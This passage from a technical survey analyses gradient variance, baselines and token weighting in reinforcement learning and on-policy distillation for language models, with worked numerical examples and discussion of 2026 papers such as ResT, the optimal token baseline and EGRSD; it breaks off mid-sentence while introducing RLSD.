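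Averaging reduces both kinds of variance but does not change bias. If each of $n$ independent samples has variance $v$ and bias $b$, their mean has an expected squared error of $b^2 + v/n$. With $b = 1$ and $v = 9$, the error is 10 for one sample and 1.09 for a hundred, and no number of samples can bring it below 1.

In sampled-token distillation the two variances separate exactly. If $g_t$ is the gradient from the token at position $t$ and $c_t$ is its prefix, then

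$$\operatorname{Var}(g_t) = \mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(g_t \mid c_t)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[g_t \mid c_t]\big).$$

Summing over the full vocabulary removes token-sampling variance. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), it removes no other sampling error, so it leaves rollout variance, which depends on the prefixes the student happens to reach.

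### One reward for a thousand tokens

Suppose a rollout has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 affect whether the answer is correct. GRPO multiplies all 1,000 gradients by the same advantage $A$. Let $h_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$, and assume that the products $A h_t$ are uncorrelated and equally large on average. The 980 tokens that don't affect the outcome then contribute 98% of the gradient's variance but nothing to its expected value, for the same reason that a baseline contributes nothing. Leaving them out would cut the variance by a factor of 50, so keeping them requires 50 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

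Li and colleagues call this dilution in *OPPO*. If $k$ of $T$ tokens are responsible for the outcome, only a share $k/T$ of the credit reaches them, here 2%. However, the 20 tokens still get the full advantage, and the contributions of the others cancel out over many rollouts, so no signal is lost in expectation and the only harm is noise.

A trainer does not know which 20 tokens matter. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResT*, use entropy as a guide for models that call external tools, whose answers mix free reasoning with tool names, parameters and format tags. They start from the fact that averaging over $G$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $G$. The variance of a single rollout's gradient is at most its expected squared size. Each $h_t$ has mean zero given its prefix, so the cross terms between positions vanish and the squared size of $\sum_t h_t$ is, on average, a sum over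 tokens. At the logits, each token's share has a simple form:

$$\mathbb E\,\|e_{y_t} - \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)\|^2 = 1 - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)^2 \;\le\; 1 - e^{-H_t},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model in training. For the three-token distribution in the first section, the expected squared size is 0.49 at an entropy of 0.83 nats. It falls to 0.018 when the larger logit brings the entropy down to 0.06.

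With token weights $w_t$ that add up to $T$, the resulting bound is

$$\operatorname{Var}(g) \le \mathbb E[A^2] \sum_t \beta_t w_t^2.$$

Here $\beta_t$ combines the factor $1 - e^{-H_t}$ with the squared norm of the matrix that relates logits to parameters. Minimising the sum gives $w_t \propto 1/\beta_t$. If half of the tokens have $\beta = 1$ and half have $\beta = 9$, the best weights are 1.8 and 0.2 respectively, and the bound is 64% lower than with equal weights.

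Pulling the factor $\mathbb E[A^2]$ out of the sum assumes that the advantage is independent of the gradients, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. But if the advantage were independent of every $h_t$, the expected gradient would be zero and there would be nothing to learn. The bound describes the 980 irrelevant tokens well but the 20 decisive ones badly. The constraint that fixes the sum of the weights does not keep the expected gradient the same, although the paper states that the estimator stays unbiased.

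*ResT* averages the entropy within each type of text, such as tool names or reasoning, and uses these averages to set the initial weights. During training it lowers the weights of format tags and raises those of parameters and reasoning. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, it scored 1.5 to 8.8 points higher than GRPO at all four model sizes. The largest gap was for a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 48.0 before training, 41.6 after GRPO and 50.4 after *ResT*.

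The paper's ablations give the variance argument little support. With constant weights for each type of text, the version closest to the theorem, accuracy on the API-Bank test was lower than GRPO's for two of the three models tested:

| Model | GRPO | *ResT* with constant weights | Full *ResT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.65 | 61.14 | 64.99 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 65.33 | 67.84 | 68.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.50 | 65.83 | 70.69 |

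Another ablation raises doubts about how precise these scores are. *ResT* multiplies all rewards by a factor that shrinks as training proceeds. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to the group, so according to the published formulas, removing this one should change almost nothing. Yet removing it lowered the largest model's score by 6.5 points. Either the code differs from the formulas, or two nearly identical runs can differ by more than the method's gain over GRPO.

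### Choosing a baseline to reduce variance

A trainer can also reduce variance by replacing the group's mean reward, GRPO's baseline, with a better one. To find the constant that minimises the variance, write $S = \sum_t h_t$ for a rollout's total gradient and minimise $\mathbb E[(R-B)^2\|S\|^2]$ over $B$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$B^\star = \frac{\mathbb E[R\,\|S\|^2]}{\mathbb E[\|S\|^2]}.$$

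This is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to rollouts with large gradients. It equals the plain mean only if gradient size is uncorrelated with reward.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, extend this result to a separate baseline $B_t$ at each position. The exact optimum contains the inner products of the gradients at every pair of positions. Computing them would require storing a vector as long as the list of model parameters for every token, so the paper makes two approximations. It assumes that gradients within a rollout tend to point in similar directions and that their advantages tend to have the same sign, which lets a sum of squared gradient sizes stand in for the inner products. It then assumes that the squared sizes still to come are about the same for all rollouts in the group, and drops them. For $N$ rollouts, each with a single reward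 $R_i$ at its end, the result is

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i W_{i,t}\, R_i}{\sum_i W_{i,t}}, \qquad W_{i,t} = \sum_{j \le t} \big\|e_{y_{i,j}} - \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_{i,j})\big\|^2.$$

$W_{i,t}$ is the sum of the squared logit gradients of rollout $i$ so far. It depends only on the output probabilities, so computing it requires no extra backward pass. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct and has $W_{i,t} = 30$, while the three wrong ones have 10 each. The baseline is then 0.5, whereas the plain mean would be 0.25. This lowers the correct rollout's advantage from 0.75 to 0.5 and each wrong rollout's from −0.25 to −0.5.

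The experiments used Qwen models trained on mathematics, and the scores are each method's best during training (avg@32). With the method, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model reached 30.3 on AIME 2025 and 37.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 25.3 and 31.4 with GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that could run Python code, the corresponding scores were 28.1 and 41.5, compared with 18.5 and 27.6. The competing runs eventually collapsed with a surge in gradient norm, so the gains partly reflect longer stable training. With groups of only four rollouts, the method did about as well as with 32 and used roughly two thirds fewer tokens.

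It is less clear how far the theory explains these results. The proof that a varying baseline beats a constant one applies to the approximate objective. The practical baseline is also slightly biased, because $W_{i,t}$ includes the sampled token's own gradient and each rollout's reward enters its own baseline. Each rollout's reward also enters GRPO's group mean, but there it only multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/N$ (before the division by the standard deviation). In the new baseline, it can also change the expected gradient's direction. The paper puts the bias at order $1/N$, which may not be negligible with four rollouts.

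A variant that used only the current token's squared gradient did worse, and the paper presents this as evidence that gradients at different positions are correlated. This seems to contradict *ResT*, where the cross terms vanish, but both can be right. Although $h_t$ has mean zero given its prefix, $A^2 h_t$ need not, because the advantage depends on $y_t$ and on everything after it. However, the comparison is weak evidence for correlation, since a single squared gradient also fluctuates much more than a running sum.

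### Scoring only the sampled token

In distillation the same calculation shows how much noise the choice of token adds. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives the variance of the sampled-token loss, $-d_t$, at a fixed prefix. In the notation used here it is

$$\mathbb E_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(d_t + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)\big)^2\Big].$$

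In the two-token example, where the student assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the teacher assigns 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.037 and the standard deviation of the loss is 0.24. The update has a mean size of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Averaging the update over a hundred independent visits to such prefixes reduces its standard deviation to a quarter of the mean.

*KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise with a baseline. The expected log-probability gap at a prefix is minus the reverse KL, so subtracting it from the gap $d_t$ gives the advantage $d_t + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T)$. This needs both full distributions in the forward pass, but the backward pass still involves only one token. For example, if a student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives each only 0.01, either draw has a gap of −3.9.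 The plain update pushes down whichever token is drawn, and these pushes cancel on average. The baseline makes both advantages zero, which removes the noise.

It does not always help. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, it raises the variance of the update by 12%. The formula by which Oh and colleagues predict a reduction treats the gap as unrelated to the size of $h_t$, and here the rare token has both the large gap and the large gradient. The optimal baseline, which weights gaps by squared gradients, is +0.61 there, whereas the KL baseline is −0.04. With +0.61 both draws produce the same update of size 0.15. (Two-token vocabularies always allow this; real ones do not.)

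Across seven pairs of models, the KL baseline improved average accuracy over plain sampled-token distillation by up to 3.6 points. It matched the full-vocabulary loss with up to 57.7% less running time. The KL estimate does not have to be exact, since one that is off by 10% still gives about 99% of the predicted variance reduction. Oh and colleagues therefore also compute the baseline from only the student's $k$ most likely tokens, which introduces no bias because the baseline does not depend on the token drawn. Using the same truncated KL as the loss introduces bias, because the loss then ignores the rest of the vocabulary.

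Other experiments suggest that token-sampling variance is often a minor problem. *REVO* (2026) found no advantage for the truncated loss over the sampled-token loss, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found the same patterns with sampled losses as with full-vocabulary losses. A batch of a hundred rollouts can contain several hundred thousand sampled tokens, and averaging over them removes much of the noise.

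In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where bias mattered more. They distilled a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a Qwen2.5 student of the same size, and the two models sometimes split the same text into different tokens. The student may write the marker that opens its reasoning in pieces that the teacher would never use. The teacher then gives the first piece a low probability because of how the text is split, not because of what it says. Further sampling repeats this error rather than averaging it out. Excluding the affected tokens from the loss raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 36.4 to 40.7.

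The paper's own method compares the two models over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each prefix and also stops the student from sampling very unlikely tokens. It scored 41.7 without the exclusion and 41.5 with it. With the mismatch removed, the richer comparison therefore adds less than a point. In a separate test on AIME 2024, the 32-token comparison alone scored 17.7 (avg@32), below the sampled-token loss at 20.4. Adding the restriction on sampling raised the score to 23.6. Variants with a correction that makes the truncated loss unbiased did no better.

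### Counting the consequences of a token

A word may look fine to the teacher and still lead the student into a passage where the two models disagree at every step. The sampled-token loss leaves this out. To include such consequences, the sequence-level estimate multiplies each token's gradient by all the gaps from that position on:

$$g_{\mathrm{tok}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\, h_t, \qquad g_{\mathrm{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{u=t}^{T} d_u\Big) h_t.$$

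According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the token-level estimate is unbiased for the KL at fixed prefixes but generally biased for the KL between whole answers. The bias is the expected value of the missing terms $d_u h_t$ with $u > t$.

In return, the token-level estimate is less noisy. If every gap is at most $B_d$ in size and every $h_t$ at most $B_h$, the token-level gradient cannot exceed $T B_d B_h$, so its variance is at most of order $T^2$. The sequence-level gradient contains on the order of $T^2$ products, so its variance bound grows as $T^4$. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raises the first bound a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold. Fu and colleagues derive both as worst-case bounds, which are loose for typical text because they allow all the gradients to point in the same direction. The part of the token-level variance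 that comes from sampling tokens at given prefixes grows only in proportion to $T$.

Fu and colleagues also trained a small student network, with about 4,000 parameters, to move a point along a line. One teacher moved the point from +2 to −3, and another moved it from −2 to +3. They multiplied the gap $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount, so $\gamma = 0$ gave the token-level estimate and $\gamma = 1$ gave the sequence-level one. With $\gamma = 0$, the student moved towards both targets in all three training seeds. With $\gamma = 1$, it often drifted elsewhere, and in several runs the gradient variance late in training was at least ten times as high as with small $\gamma$.

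*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports a larger experiment with the opposite result. It distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into one with 8 billion, and sequence-level losses reduced the KL between whole answers faster than token-level losses did. Variance reduction made a large difference. One token-level loss used a lower-variance estimate of the KL but had the wrong gradient, and it made little progress. The comparison somewhat favours sequence-level losses because it measures the KL they minimise rather than accuracy on problems. Still, it suggests that the extra noise is manageable and that the choice of loss depends on how well the trainer can reduce variance. The missing terms may have been small in the setting where Thinking Machines Lab saw no improvement from crediting later gaps to earlier tokens.

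### The best factor for a noisy signal

Given a noisy signal, how much should a trainer reduce it? Suppose a token's signal is $m + \varepsilon$, where $m$ is the correct value and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $v$. Multiplying by a factor $\lambda$ gives an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb E\big[(\lambda(m+\varepsilon) - m)^2\big] = (1-\lambda)^2 m^2 + \lambda^2 v.$$

The first term is bias from shrinking the signal and the second is the remaining noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

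$$\lambda^\star = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + v}.$$

Take two tokens with $m = 1$ and noise standard deviations of 0.5 and 3:

| | Deviation 0.5 | Deviation 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best factor | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Squared error before shrinking | 0.25 | 9.00 | 9.25 |
| Squared error after shrinking | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Expected signal before shrinking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected signal after shrinking | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

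The error falls by 88%, but the expected signal also falls by more than half. Almost all of that lost signal comes from the noisy token, although its correct signal is as strong as the other token's. To use the formula, a trainer also needs to know $m$ and $v$, or at least their ratio. Ke and colleagues derive a weight from the formula by estimating that ratio from the teacher's entropy, as a later section describes.

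The derivation treats each token as if the model would learn from it alone. If 100 tokens carry the same signal $m = 1$, each with independent noise of standard deviation 3, their plain average has a squared error of $9/100 = 0.09$. Multiplying each token's signal by 0.1, the best factor for a single token, gives the average an expected value of 0.1 and a squared error of $0.9^2 + 0.0009$, or about 0.81, which is nine times as large. The best factor for the average is $1/(1 + 0.09)$, or about 0.92, which barely changes the signal.

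Training is much closer to the second case. A batch contains many tokens with related signals, and a small learning rate averages over many batches. Multiplying every token's weight by the same factor has little effect, because Adam and similar optimisers rescale the gradient by its recent size. The tokens' relative weights are what matter.

The best relative weights depend on whether the noisy and the precise tokens carry the same signal. If they do, weights proportional to $1/v$ are best. For the two tokens in the table, these weights are 0.97 and 0.03 when they add up to 1. They keep the expected signal at 1 and give the weighted average a variance of 0.24, compared with 2.31 for the plain average. But a noisy token where the student chooses a method of proof may teach something that no arithmetic token does. With weights of 0.97 and 0.03, the student learns this 36 times more slowly than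 the arithmetic. Averaging over more rollouts would have reduced the noise without slowing that learning.

### Errors that tokens share

The example with 100 tokens assumed independent noise. If the errors of any two tokens have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $v = 9$, $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the variance of the average is 0.98, compared with 0.09 without correlation, and it stays above 0.9 even with a million tokens. The best shrinkage factor for the average drops from 0.92 to about 0.5, so modest correlation restores much of the reason to shrink.

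When a lucky guess at the end earns faulty reasoning a reward of 1, all the tokens in that rollout share the undeserved credit. If the student wrote the same phrase 50 times, the error is repeated in 50 similar gradients. Other rollouts can correct this, since the student will not always guess right. A long rollout therefore provides far fewer independent pieces of evidence than it has tokens, and adding rollouts helps more than adding tokens to each one.

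More rollouts do not help when the teacher is wrong. Fu and colleagues show a student that fell into a repetition loop while the teacher kept giving the repeated tokens high probability. Every pass through the loop received the same favorable signal, as would any other rollout that reached it. The loss can also have a systematic effect. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL lowered the student's entropy and forward KL raised it, with every teacher and whether or not the student wrote the training text.

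With a bias $b$ in the signal, the best factor becomes

$$\lambda^\star = \frac{m(m+b)}{(m+b)^2 + v}.$$

If $m = 1$ and the noise is negligible, the best factor is 0.5 when the teacher overstates the signal by $b = 1$. When the teacher understates the signal by half ($b = -0.5$), the best factor is 2, so the token deserves more weight. When $b = -1.5$, the signal points the wrong way, and the best nonnegative weight is zero, however many tokens the trainer averages. The variance does not distinguish these cases. A teacher that makes the same mistake every time has $v = 0$, so the formula for pure noise would give its signal full weight.

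## How a weight changes the expected update

A trainer can make the policy gradient less noisy by subtracting a baseline from the reward or by giving noisy tokens less weight. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update, but weighting tokens generally does, and can reverse the update's direction even when every weight is positive.

### Where the proof for baselines fails

Fix a prefix $c$ and write $h(v) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid c)$. A baseline $b$ drops out of the expected update because the gradients of the next-token probabilities sum to zero. Now multiply each token's term by a weight $w(v)$:

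$$\mathbb E[w(v)\,b\,h(v)] = b\sum_v w(v)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v \mid c).$$

This weighted sum is still zero if the weight depends only on the prefix, such as a weight based on the entropy of the next-token distribution, because the weight factors out of the sum. The sum can be nonzero if the weight depends on the sampled token, for example through its probability or log-probability gap. The baseline then affects what the model learns, and so does adding a constant to every reward. Han and Hu (2026) show this in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* for clipped probability ratios, which are one kind of token-dependent weight.

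Prefix-dependent weights have a milder effect on the update. They keep the expected direction at each prefix but change how much each prefix counts in the total. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two independent coin flips, each controlled by its own parameter. The advantage is the number of heads minus one. With equal weights, the expected update, averaged over the two flips, is $(0.125, 0.125)$. With weights of 1.8 on the first flip and 0.2 on the second, it is $(0.225, 0.025)$. The weights are positive and average 1, and every advantage keeps its sign, but the model now learns the second flip nine times more slowly than the first.

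### Two tokens and a reward that ignores the choice

Suppose a prefix has two possible next tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the advantage is $A$ whichever one the model picks. The reward gives no reason to prefer either. By the softmax gradient, the likely token's logit moves by $0.1\,w_1 A$ when the model samples that token and by $-0.9\,w_2 A$ when it samples the other. The expected push is

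$$0.9 \times 0.1\,w_1 A - 0.1 \times 0.9\,w_2 A = 0.09\,(w_1 - w_2)\,A.$$

| Weight | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Expected push at $A = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.072 |
| 2 minus probability | 1.1 | 1.9 | −0.072 |

Advantage Reweighting, the mild rule of Yang and colleagues, gives a push of +0.022 at $\alpha = 0.3$.

The same thing happens with a larger vocabulary. The sum $\sum_v w(v)\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(v \mid c)$ is the gradient of the average weight, with the weights held constant, so a positive advantage makes the model favour tokens with high weights, as if the weight were a reward. If the weight is the token's surprisal, $-\log \pi_\theta(v \mid c)$, the average weight is the entropy, and an identity in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) implies that the sum is exactly the gradient of the entropy. Surprisal weights therefore act as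 an entropy bonus where the expected advantage is positive and as an entropy penalty where it is negative.

This push can outweigh a real difference in reward. Suppose the expected advantage is 0.55 after the likely token and 0.65 after the unlikely one. With equal weights, the push on the likely token's logit is $0.09 \times (0.55 - 0.65) = -0.009$, which favours the better token. With weights equal to probability, it is $0.09 \times (0.9 \times 0.55 - 0.1 \times 0.65) = +0.039$, which is about four times as large and favours the worse token.

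### When advantages that average to zero cancel the push

GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the rollouts for a prompt. At the first token, all the rollouts share the same prefix, the prompt. If the choice of token there does not matter, positive and negative advantages balance after either choice, so the expected update is zero. The expected update is also zero when a single weight multiplies a whole rollout. Han and Hu prove that the mean weighted gradient is then the same constant for every rollout, so its products with the advantages sum to zero.

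At later prefixes the expected advantage is usually not zero. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. After a prefix that leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, the expected advantage is 0.6, and weights equal to probability push the likely token's logit by +0.043. After a prefix with a 20% success rate, the push is −0.043. These two pushes occur at different prefixes and cancel only to the extent that the model's parameters treat the prefixes alike. For the whole rollout, Han and Hu derive the extra term in the expected update as

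$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(R,\; \sum_t m(c_t)\Big), \qquad m(c) = \mathbb E[w(v)\,h(v) \mid c].$$

It vanishes if the total push along a rollout is uncorrelated with the reward.

Some rules also make the weight depend on the sign of the advantage, and then the push remains even at the first token. If the unlikely token gets a weight of 1.5 in correct rollouts and all other weights are 1, the push is −0.045 in correct rollouts and zero in wrong ones, so the two do not cancel.

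In the same example, with an advantage of 1, sampling the likely token lowers the entropy at a rate of 0.040 per unit of step size, and sampling the unlikely token raises it at a rate of 0.356. The likely token comes up nine times as often, so with equal weights the two effects cancel. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that they cancel for any vocabulary. With weights equal to probability, entropy falls at a rate of 0.028, and with weights of 2 minus probability, it rises at the same rate. Both signs flip where the expected advantage is negative, so weighting by probability makes the model more certain after promising prefixes and less certain after bad ones.

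Entropy often collapses under GRPO even with equal weights. Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to likely tokens being sampled more often, but their own mathematical identity shows that frequency alone has no net effect. The fall must come from a correlation between advantages and token probabilities. They also argue that this correlation is weak in long rollouts, so a weight only slightly above 1 on the unlikely tokens of correct answers could make entropy rise instead of fall. If so, a weighting rule designed to reduce variance could easily change how entropy evolves as a side effect.

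### Removing the push by centering

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, met the same push in a different problem. The software that generates rollouts often computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. If the sampler uses $q$ and the trainer uses $\pi_\theta$, ignoring the difference amounts to giving each token the weight $q/\pi_\theta$. At a fixed prefix, the expected update splits into two parts:

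$$\mathbb E_q[R\,h] = \mathbb E_q[R]\;\mathbb E_q[h] + \operatorname{Cov}_q(R, h).$$

They call the first part drift and the second signal. Drift pulls the trained model towards the sampler whenever the expected reward is positive, whether or not the choice of token affected the reward. The trainer then copies the updated parameters back to the sampler, so the error can build up. In their runs on the Countdown puzzle with a deliberately perturbed sampler, training was least stable with rewards of 1 and 0 and most stable with group-centred rewards. This fits the formula, because centring brings the expected reward closer to zero at most prefixes.

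Score centering subtracts $\mathbb E_q[h]$ from each token's gradient. Marek and Ryabinin prove that this exactly removes drift at every prefix. The remaining term is the covariance under the sampler, which is still not quite the on-policy gradient. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a sampler that stored numbers at reduced precision, plain policy gradient did about as well as the corrected methods under mild rounding, and score centering gained an advantage as the rounding became more severe.

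The counterpart for a token weight is to subtract $m(c)$ from $w(v)h(v)$. In the two-token example, with expected advantages $A_1$ and $A_2$ after the two tokens, the expected push on the likely token's logit becomes

$$0.09\,(A_1 - A_2)\,(0.1\,w_1 + 0.9\,w_2).$$

With positive weights, this always favours the better token. The last factor is 0.18 for weights equal to probability and 1.82 for 2 minus probability, so the model now learns the same preference under both rules, but about ten times faster under the second. Using an exact estimate of the expected reward at each prefix as the baseline would have the same effect on average, but GRPO has no such estimate. The score centering experiments concern mismatched samplers, so they don't show whether centering improves a weighting rule.

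### Where distillation ends up

In distillation, the teacher sets a target, and a weight may change the speed of learning without changing where it ends. The weighted loss is

$$\sum_c w(c)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big),$$

summed over the prefixes in the training data. Every term is at least zero, and is zero only when the student matches the teacher. If the student can match the teacher at every prefix, it does so at the optimum for any positive weights. The same is true with reverse KL.

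Sampled-token distillation still has its optimum where the student matches the teacher, even with positive token-dependent weights. The expected update is zero only if $w(v)\,d(v)$ has the same value for every token, where $d(v)$ is the log-probability gap between student and teacher. Because the weights are positive, the gaps must then be all positive, all negative or all zero. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so only all zero is possible. When the student trains on teacher-written text, token-dependent weights can move the optimum. For example, Dynamic Fine-Tuning multiplies the loss by the student's own probability, which in effect maximises $\sum_v \pi_T(v)\,\pi_\theta(v)$. If the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this sum is highest when the student gives the first token a probability of 1.

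When the student cannot match the teacher everywhere, the weights determine which mismatches remain. Suppose a student is too small to tell two prefixes apart, so it must use the same distribution for both. The teacher gives a token probability 0.9 after the first prefix and 0.3 after the second. Under forward KL, the student's best probability for that token is 0.6 if the prefixes have equal weights and 0.75 if the first has three times the weight of the second.

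A student with a privileged teacher faces this problem at any size, because it cannot see the solution. Write $r$ for the solution and $\bar\pi_T$ for the teacher's distribution averaged over the solutions that are possible given the prefix. Nguyen and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb E_r\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, r)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big) = I(v; r \mid c) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi_T(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

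The first term is the mutual information between the next token and the solution, and the student cannot reduce it. The best it can do is match the averaged teacher. For example, let half of the solutions use induction and half list cases. At some prefix the teacher gives "induction" 0.99 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. The student's target is 0.645, and 0.32 nats of loss remain. The target's entropy is 0.65 nats, about twice the teacher's average. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the target is never less uncertain than the teacher is on average. (A dataset usually has one solution per problem, so the averaging probably takes place across problems that look alike to the student.)

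A weight that depends only on information available to the student leaves this target at 0.645. A weight based on the teacher's entropy also depends on the hidden solution, so it can move the target. If the weight is 1 in the confident case and 0.25 in the other, the target rises to 0.85. Reverse KL shifts the target in the same direction even without weights, because its optimum is a normalised geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, which gives 0.87 here.

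The unavoidable loss is not necessarily harmful. According to *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), it corrupts training and leaks the solution into the student, whereas an external teacher without privileged information avoids this problem. But the mutual information does not depend on the student's parameters, so its expected gradient is zero. Any harm must come from individual updates, each of which pulls the student towards one particular solution. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a hidden choice between two equally good phrasings produces the same kind of loss without affecting accuracy.

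The gap limits what weighting can achieve. In an example from *PAST* (2026), an answer is a string of bits and is correct if all the bits are equal. The student picks each bit at random, so with ten bits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's answer and repeats it at every position, which always succeeds. But given only the prefix, that last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's distribution averaged over both values is identical to the student's. The expected update is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a positive weight that depends only on the prefix.

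Real teachers may also have their largest advantage where the student is least able to imitate them. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a correct answer from 77% of failed prefixes when it was shown the solution, and from 37% when it was not. On prefixes from verified solutions, the difference was only 4 percentage points. The teacher's entropy was also higher at the failed prefixes (0.461 compared with 0.274), so a rule that gives more weight where the teacher is confident would shift weight away from those prefixes.

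### Keeping the average weight at one

Halving every weight halves the gradient, which in plain gradient descent is the same as halving the learning rate. Two rules with different average weights therefore also differ in step size. The usual remedy is to rescale the weights of each rollout so that they average 1:

$$\tilde w_t = w_t\,\frac{T}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j}.$$

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* for weights that estimate how much each token affects the final answer. They warn that without it, the effective step size varies from rollout to rollout. If two equally long rollouts had average weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the second would count three times as much. Adam can compensate for a factor that all rollouts share, but not for this difference between them.

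Mean-one normalisation fixes the sum of the weights, but the size of the gradient can still change. Suppose half the tokens have an influence of 0.1 and half have an influence of 2. Giving the first half a weight of 1.5 and the second half a weight of 0.5 reduces the average influence by 45%, and swapping the weights raises it by 45%. A fair comparison may therefore also need matched gradient norms or separately tuned learning rates. A later section covers runs that test normalisation.

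Normalising within a rollout can also make a weight that was set by the prefix alone depend on the sampled token. Suppose the first token of a ten-token answer has a raw weight of 1, and the other nine each have a raw weight of 1 if the first token is A and 3 if it is B. After dividing by the rollout's average weight, the first token's weight is 1 if it is A and about 0.36 if it is B. If the advantage is positive and the same for both, the model would drift towards A. Normalising over the whole batch nearly removes this effect, because one token barely changes the batch average, but it lets some rollouts count more than others.

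Normalised weights are often described as redistributing credit. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) makes each rollout's weights sum to 1, so that a rule changes only how the rollout's advantage is divided among its tokens. This guarantees only that the total stays the same. Lafuente-Mercado offers no convergence guarantee and acknowledges that the new estimate is biased relative to equal weighting. Nguyen and colleagues contrast such weights with proper reward redistribution, which builds a new reward for each token under conditions that preserve the total return or the best policy.

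In Lafuente-Mercado's test on 200 mathematics problems, equal weights gave the highest accuracy, 62.0%, when the model always chose its most likely token. Weighting tokens by surprisal gave 52.0%, with weights so uneven that only about 5% of the tokens effectively counted. Weighting tokens by how much the entropy fell after them gave 60.0% but had the best pass@4, 70.0% against 67.5% for equal weights. Each method had one training run, and with 200 problems the standard error of each score is over three points, so only the low accuracy of surprisal weighting stands out.

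## Weighting by the teacher's confidence

A trainer who runs the teacher over a student's rollout gets the teacher's whole next-token distribution at every prefix, so the teacher's entropy comes almost free. Several methods use it to decide how much each token should count. The argument for giving less weight to tokens where the teacher is uncertain has three premises:

1. The teacher's entropy varies along an answer.
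2. Where it is high, the training signal has more noise relative to its correct value.
3. A token with a noisier signal deserves less weight.

Giving noisy tokens less weight makes sense if more precise tokens teach the same thing, as discussed above. But higher entropy in the teacher's distribution does not necessarily mean a noisier signal. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a confident teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. In sampled-token distillation, the variance of the update is then 8.2 times its squared mean. If the student gives 0.6 and 0.4 and a maximally uncertain teacher gives 0.5 and 0.5, the variance is only 0.09 times the squared mean. The confident teacher's signal is far noisier here because the noise depends on how much the two models disagree and how rarely the student samples the token where they disagree most. Whether uncertain teachers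 give noisier signals in practice is an empirical question.

Ke and colleagues used this argument to design Entropy-Guided Reinforced Self-Distillation (EGRSD), a method for self-distillation with a privileged teacher. EGRSD multiplies three factors at each token: the rollout's advantage, a ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and a gate that shrinks as the teacher's entropy grows. The first two factors come from a method called RLSD, and the gate is new.

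### Direction from the reward, size from the teacher

*Self-Distilled RLVR* introduced RLSD (reinforcement learning with self-distillation) to fix problems with plain self-distillation. In the paper's experiments, validation accuracy under plain self-distillation peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. The trained model also began to refer to a "reference solution" that it could not see. Using only the teacher's most likely token as the target made this leakage worse. The paper concludes that the teacher should not decide which tokens become more likely.

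RLSD leaves that decision to the answer checker. It multiplies the rollout's advantage $A$ by

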